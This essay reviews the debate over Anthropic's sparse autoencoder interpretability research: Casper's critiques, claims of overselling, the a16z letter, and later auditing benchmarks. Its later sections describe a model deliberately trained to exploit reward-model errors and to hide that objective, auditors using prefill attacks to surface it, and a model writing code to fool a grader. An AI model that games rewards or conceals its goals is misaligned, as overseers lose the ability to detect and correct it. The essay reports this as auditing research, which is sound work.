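Casper praised one SAE result. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Sam Marks and colleagues worked on a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies and had wrongly learned to rely on gender. They identified the features the classifier depended on, judged which ones were about gender, and switched those off. Casper considered this a proof of concept on a useful task that had not been cherry-picked. Unlike the Golden Gate demonstration, the work started with a fault that an engineer might want to fix.

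A later LessWrong post reported that deleting gendered words from the biographies also did well. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than he thought and said he was now less confident that the method would work on a harder one. He still thought the principle was sound, because his team had removed the bias without labelled data that separated gender from profession, and he knew of almost no other technique that could do so. Deleting words works for gender because particular words give it away. It would be much harder to do this for one of Marks's own examples, distinguishing a model that gives the answer it believes from one that gives the answer it thinks the user believes. Another commenter doubted that the problem would arise much in practice, since anyone prepared to put so much effort into interpretability could collect better data instead.

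Marks also disputed what the probing experiments had tested. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce better classifiers than a linear probe, because there was never a strong reason to expect classifiers that rely on only a few concepts to work better on unfamiliar data. Another commenter suggested that a model's concept of harmful intent may overlap heavily with ours without being identical. An SAE that captured the model's concept would do worse than a probe trained on the human one, but could be a better guide to what the model will do. On this view, a fairer test would be to predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it is about to refuse a request. These are good reasons not to use the probing results to judge whether SAEs find real concepts. But for an engineer who wants to catch harmful requests, the linear probe still works better and needs less compute.

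SAEs may do better on tasks that need a shared vocabulary. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (October 2026) compares SAE features with ordinary dense representations at matching material across formal languages. Between Lean 4 and three other languages for writing computer-checked proofs, SAE features scored 0.03 to 0.30 higher than dense representations and also beat methods that compare the text directly. On seven programming languages, SAE features scored between 0.058 lower and 0.007 higher than dense representations, and comparing the text directly worked better than SAEs every time.

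The most important defence of SAEs is that they might find things nobody knew to look for. Training a linear probe takes labelled examples, so somebody has to choose the concept first. Smith and colleagues remained hopeful about using SAEs to investigate mysterious behaviour, and one member of the team wrote in the discussion that "most of the cool applications of SAEs are hypothesis generation and discovery". Marks understood Nanda, who leads the team, to believe that nearly all the value of interpretability lay in finding problems nobody had anticipated. Marks himself put the share at about 35%, and thought most of the rest lay in cases like the biographies, where people know the concept but lack data that isolates it.

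There is some evidence for this use. While preparing the harmful-intent test, Smith and colleagues noticed from their SAE probes that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. They removed the differences, which probably helped the linear probes too. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature for ungrammatical text that repeatedly conflicted with the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. They had three language models classify 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote differed from the dataset's label on about a quarter of them. On those sentences, the single feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression.

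But SAEs should be compared with simpler methods for discovery too. Kantamneni and colleagues later found that an ordinary logistic regression probe pointed to the same mislabelled sentences. In another dataset, an SAE feature for punctuation led them to notice that AI-written texts ended in a full stop more often than human ones, and a plain probe revealed that as well. They had noticed both problems through the SAE first, so its readable features may save time even when another method could find the same thing. Marks had seen a similar result in an exercise where investigators searched for a model's hidden objective. SAEs helped, but so did semantic search through the training data.

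## Was the work oversold, and did Anthropic turn it to practical safety tasks?

Casper also complained in *EIS XIII* that Anthropic oversold its interpretability research in the name of safety. He was starting to wonder how much of the team's agenda was practical safety work and how much was an attempt to "score points in social media, news, and government". His reason was that members of the team knew of the long-standing demand for practical tests and kept saying that real-world safety was their motive, but still hadn't shown that their methods could compete on practical tasks.

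### Three sweeping sentences

Casper objected to three sentences as "Motte and Bailey" claims. The term describes arguing for an ambitious claim but retreating to a modest one when challenged. The evidence supports a modest reading of each sentence but not an ambitious one.

The first claim about Anthropic's 2023 paper is that "sparse autoencoders could recover monosemantic features from a small one-layer transformer". A monosemantic feature responds to a single concept. Templeton and colleagues explain that the earlier work concentrated on features for easily recognised text, such as Arabic script and DNA sequences, which made it possible to check whether a feature responded to only one concept. The claim is true if it means that SAEs found some monosemantic features, but overstated if it means that SAE features are monosemantic in general.

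The paper's list of key results begins with "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models". The team had studied one layer of one large model. The features it sampled at random were more interpretable than neurons on average, which is decent evidence, but about two-thirds of the features in the largest dictionary were dead. When the team introduced its first examples, it described the goal as "just to demonstrate that interpretable features exist".

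The third, "The resulting features are highly abstract: multilingual, multimodal", is the hardest to defend. In the introduction, the team wrote that *many* features were like this, but the list of key results omits "many". The evidence for the claim was mostly a collection of examples.

Anyone who read the whole paper would have found the caveats, so the overselling was mild by the standards of company research. Casper had more reason to object to the opening paragraph, where the team recalled a worry that SAEs might not scale and so would be "unable to practically contribute to AI safety". Scaling them up removed one reason to doubt that SAEs would be useful, but didn't show that they were.

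### Illusions, reviewers and the press

Casper also criticised the paper for omitting earlier work on interpretability illusions, citing Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) as an example. They looked for a common theme in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron or direction in BERT, an older language model. They often found a clear theme, but a different one when they used another collection of text. In a hypothetical case, a direction might seem to represent "lemons" in a set of recipes and "yellow cars" in a set of news reports. Each collection covers only a narrow range of language, so its top examples can make a complicated direction look simple.

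Anthropic's method is open to the same mistake, since people interpreted features largely from their top examples in one dataset. The team took some precautions, such as scoring weaker activations as well as strong ones. But a commenter on *EIS XIII* looked through the examples for a feature about dangerous AI and found text about machines programmed to destroy rival technology among the weakest activations. The commenter worried that such a feature would make a poor alarm, because no threshold above zero would separate relevant from irrelevant text.

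Anthropic's own follow-up gave some support to this worry. In the July 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal research notes, the team described using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate 160,000 snippets of text for their relevance to each of four concepts from the paper, then checking whether the matching features became active. One concept, the bridge, appeared too rarely to yield enough data. For the other three, the team concluded that its labels did not perfectly describe the features, and that several features may together represent one broad topic.

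Casper thought peer review would normally catch problems like these, and complained that Anthropic did not take part in it. A reviewer could have asked for the missing citation and the missing "many". In May 2026, Anthropic posted the paper on arXiv, a preprint server that does not referee papers, with the two key results unchanged. But Anthropic acknowledges in that version's abstract that the dictionaries have gaps and that there is no rigorous way to judge them.

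Casper's last criticism of the presentation was that Anthropic coordinated its publicity. He wrote that each new interpretability paper came with a long list of promotional posts from the company and its employees, and that this time Anthropic also seemed to have orchestrated a *New York Times* article for the day of release. He credited the article with discussing limitations. Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who works on interpretability, told the newspaper that many challenges remained but that "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock". This was optimistic, but far short of a claim that the problem was solved.

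### The investors' letters

Casper argued that this publicity had consequences. His most serious example was a policy submission by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The firm acknowledged that advocates of AI safety rules often point to the "black box" nature of AI models, but asserted that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". Casper wrote that how Anthropic presented its work seemed to have led to this claim.

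The May 2024 paper cannot have prompted the claim, because the firm had already made it in a letter to President Biden, which Lovely's co-written article *Lies and deception* dates to November 2023. McNamara (2023) discussed the letter in *Open Source AI* on 3 November. The firm also made the claim to the UK Parliament, in evidence to a House of Lords inquiry whose report, the Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), appeared on 2 February 2024.

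Casper's charge covered Anthropic's publicity in general, so the October 2023 paper on the one-layer model could still have influenced the Biden letter, though it is less likely to have influenced the British evidence. The inquiry took submissions from July to September 2023, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*, so anything the firm sent on time would have preceded that paper too. The disputed sentence mentions neither Anthropic nor SAEs.

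Several commenters thought Casper was blaming the wrong company. One argued that the error was a16z's, citing Olah's remark and doubts expressed in the paper about whether its methods measured the right thing. Another agreed and called the firm's statement a bald-faced lie. Lovely reports that Google DeepMind's head of mechanistic interpretability described the claim as "massively against the scientific consensus". Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, later retracted it. Another signatory of the letter, the programmer John Carmack, also admitted that the claim was false and said he hadn't proofread the letter.

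Casper called the commenters' points "basically fair" and agreed that Olah and his colleagues had explained well how much work remained. He still expected sentences like "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" to add to the public misconception. Another commenter thought it somewhat reasonable to ask researchers to write defensively, so that hostile readers could not misuse their words, but granted that the request was annoying and might not be worthwhile. Putting back the "many" would have had no downside, but probably no wording would have stopped a firm that was willing to tell two governments the problem had gone away.

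### Was scaling enough?

Other commenters defended the paper as a result in its own right. One argued that before it appeared, it was unclear whether SAEs would work worse on large models, because of engineering compromises, or better, because larger models might have less superposition. Outside researchers could run many of the practical tests Casper wanted but not the scaling experiment, which is a good argument for doing that experiment first. The same commenter was happy for Anthropic to leave other kinds of testing for later, but would be more inclined to agree with Casper if a year passed without significant progress on it.

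Another commenter considered the work useful but thought that outsiders consistently overrated it and that the team could do something about that. Inflated expectations seemed especially bad to the commenter in a field where researchers hope to test for subtle and dangerous failures. The commenter also doubted a plan, often associated with the team, to list a model's features so thoroughly that researchers could rule out hidden deception. The commenter thought this would need far better technology and much more precise results than Anthropic had, and that building small tools that were useful now seemed more informative.

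Nobody at Anthropic appears to have answered the safety-washing charge directly, but the team's publications that summer give some idea of its priorities. In a July 2024 note called "The Next Five Hurdles", Olah wrote that a year earlier he would have called superposition the field's most important problem. After very significant progress on it, he now saw five more hurdles, followed by the final challenge of understanding the network. In another note, he wrote that the SAE had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but that Claude's knowledge of the city extended to small coffee shops and street intersections. He estimated that at least a hundred times as many features remained undiscovered, and thought it might never be possible to find many of them.

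The August 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* introduced two tests of SAE quality. For the first, Claude wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they involved a given concept, such as sarcasm or the taste of coffee. The researchers took a feature that was active on only one sentence of a pair, showed Claude other texts that activated the feature, and asked which of the two sentences had also activated it. They designed this test because a "flower" feature, for instance, might activate on one kind of flower but not another. In the second test, Claude judged which of two features was more likely to activate on a given text. Several newer SAE designs beat the team's standard version on these tests.

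These are careful attempts to measure how readable features are, but none is a practical safety task. Olah measured progress by how well people understood neural networks, whereas Casper measured it by what engineers could do with that understanding. A team that believed understanding had to come first would have published much the same papers in 2024 as a team that mainly wanted credit, so the papers can't establish the motive.

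### Searching for a hidden objective

By March 2025, Anthropic had tested SAEs on a task they could have failed. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model an undesirable objective and asked other researchers to find it through an alignment audit, which investigates whether a well-behaved model is pursuing objectives its developers did not intend.

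The objective involved reward models, which score a model's answers in place of human judges during reinforcement learning. The researchers wanted a model that would do whatever it believed reward models rate highly, even when the rating was a mistake. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on invented articles, memos and research abstracts describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. For example, reward models were said to prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish.

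They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors and held back the other 5, to test whether it would learn a general objective or only 47 separate behaviors. The model began exploiting the held-out errors as well. It also exploited some new errors after reading about them in a news article in its prompt, and did so more often than when the article attributed similar preferences to, for example, mathematicians. The researchers also trained it to conceal the objective when questioned.

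Four teams who knew none of this had about three days to investigate. To succeed, a team had to identify more than 90% of the 52 errors and explain why the model ended its poems with a verse about the poem itself, which was one of the held-out errors. Three teams had the model's weights and samples of its training data, in which about one document in 10,000 was invented. The fourth team, from outside Anthropic, could only chat with the model.

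| Team | SAEs allowed? | Training data? | How it found the invented documents | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | An SAE feature for reward-model errors | 1.5 |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Prefill attacks and SAE features | 31 |
| 3 | No | Yes | Prefill attacks and keyword searches | 10 |
| 4 | No | No | Never found them | Over 70 |

In a prefill attack, the auditor writes the start of the model's answer and lets the model continue. Team 3 began answers with a supposedly private note about what the model should remember not to mention, and some of the continuations mentioned reward models. The team also had some luck, because the same made-up name occurred in two parts of the training data.

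The teams' times are very weak evidence of what SAEs contributed, because there were so few teams and they differed so much. Team 1 was a single researcher who gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors", looked through the most active features, and found one for reward-model errors. The organisers had originally planned a single team with SAEs. They split it in two only because this researcher, working from New York, solved the problem before most of the team's Californian members were awake, and they wanted to let the others continue. Those others became Team 2, which also had SAEs but needed three times as many researcher-hours as Team 3, which had none.

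Marks and colleagues then tried semantic search, a simpler method, on the same problem. It uses a small language model to convert texts into lists of numbers, then ranks documents by how close their numbers are to those of a query. With Team 1's sentence as the query, an invented document ranked twentieth. Someone reading at random would have gone through about 10,000 documents on average to find one. Team 1 had inspected almost 200 features, partly because it checked them at an unhelpful point in the sentence.

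This changed how the researchers understood Team 1's success. They had first thought that the SAE exposed hidden knowledge in the model. Semantic search can't have done that, because it doesn't use the audited model's internals, and perhaps the SAE had also just matched one text about badly behaved AI with another.

SAEs did better in further tests. Given a conversation in which the model slipped chocolate into a recipe, semantic search usually failed to find the connection to articles about reward models, since a recipe doesn't resemble them. SAE features could still be used to find it. The researchers also looked at the marker that opens the assistant's turn in a chat. Across 100 ordinary conversations, 83 of the SAE's million features were active on that marker more than 90% of the time, few enough for an auditor to read in an afternoon. Two of the 83 were about reward-model errors. But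 the researchers thought to look there only after noticing one of these features on the marker, so a blind auditor might not have tried it.

They also tried steering the model with features related to honesty, which had produced one of the neater results in the May 2024 paper. The steering didn't help with this audit, though they did not study it in much detail. They concluded that interpretability can help with audits in principle, but that they would need more blind trials to know whether it does in practice.

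The audit was much closer to what Casper had asked for than anything in the 2024 paper. Other people had set the task beforehand, the auditors worked blind, and the researchers published a comparison that made their own method look less impressive. Casper responded with a post called *EIS XV: A New Proof of Concept for Useful Interpretability*. In the comments, writing as scasper, he assumed that engineers could use the features to steer the model once they had found them, and said that finding the problem was "80% of the challenge" in this case. In practice, he expected engineers to fix such a model with more adversarial fine-tuning.

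His October 2024 predictions had been stricter. The one he thought most likely, at 60%, required researchers to find *and fix* a harmful behaviour, and to do so competitively. The audit teams only had to find the objective, and a search that needed few resources worked about as well on the prompt that had won the game. The audit doesn't satisfy a literal reading of that prediction.

### Audits and system cards in 2026

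The 2025 model may have been an unusually easy case, because its training data explicitly included the key information. AuditBench, released in 2026, is a broader test of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour between them. An AI agent investigated each model with different sets of tools. Tools that read the model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools, which need only the model's answers. The most effective of these used other models to generate varied prompts. Models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents, as the 2025 model partly had, were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations.

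Anthropic has had more success with natural language autoencoders, a 2026 method that compresses activations into ordinary sentences instead of a list of features. When Anthropic gave auditing agents the same model with the chocolate recipes, those with the new tool found the root cause more effectively than those using the baseline methods. They could also do so without the training data that all three successful human teams had relied on. This is good evidence that looking inside a model can help with an audit, but it supports a successor to SAEs more than SAEs.

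The advantage may not extend to models with no planted secret. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected surprising behaviour that models showed without any special training, such as a coding mistake caused by misleading parameter names. They edited the prompts and ran each version 30 times to measure what changed. They showed an AI agent the original transcript and asked whether a particular edit, such as renaming the parameters, would change the behaviour. Some agents could also consult an SAE, a natural language autoencoder or a third tool for reading activations, but none of these agents predicted better than one that had only the transcript. The tools' output usually described both the cause and the behaviour, which the transcript already showed, but almost never indicated that one had led to the other.

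This matters for Anthropic's safety work because Karvonen and colleagues report that the company frequently uses such tools in its system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's abilities and safety test results. Interpretability has therefore become part of how Anthropic evaluates its models, which suggests the research isn't mainly for show. Most of the researchers on this unflattering study worked at Anthropic. They warn that their test is only a proxy, because the behaviours it covered were simpler than those in system cards, such as a model writing code to fool a grader. They still recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive. They add that most of the case studies in the system cards don't compare the tools' findings with what a reader could have worked out from the transcript alone.
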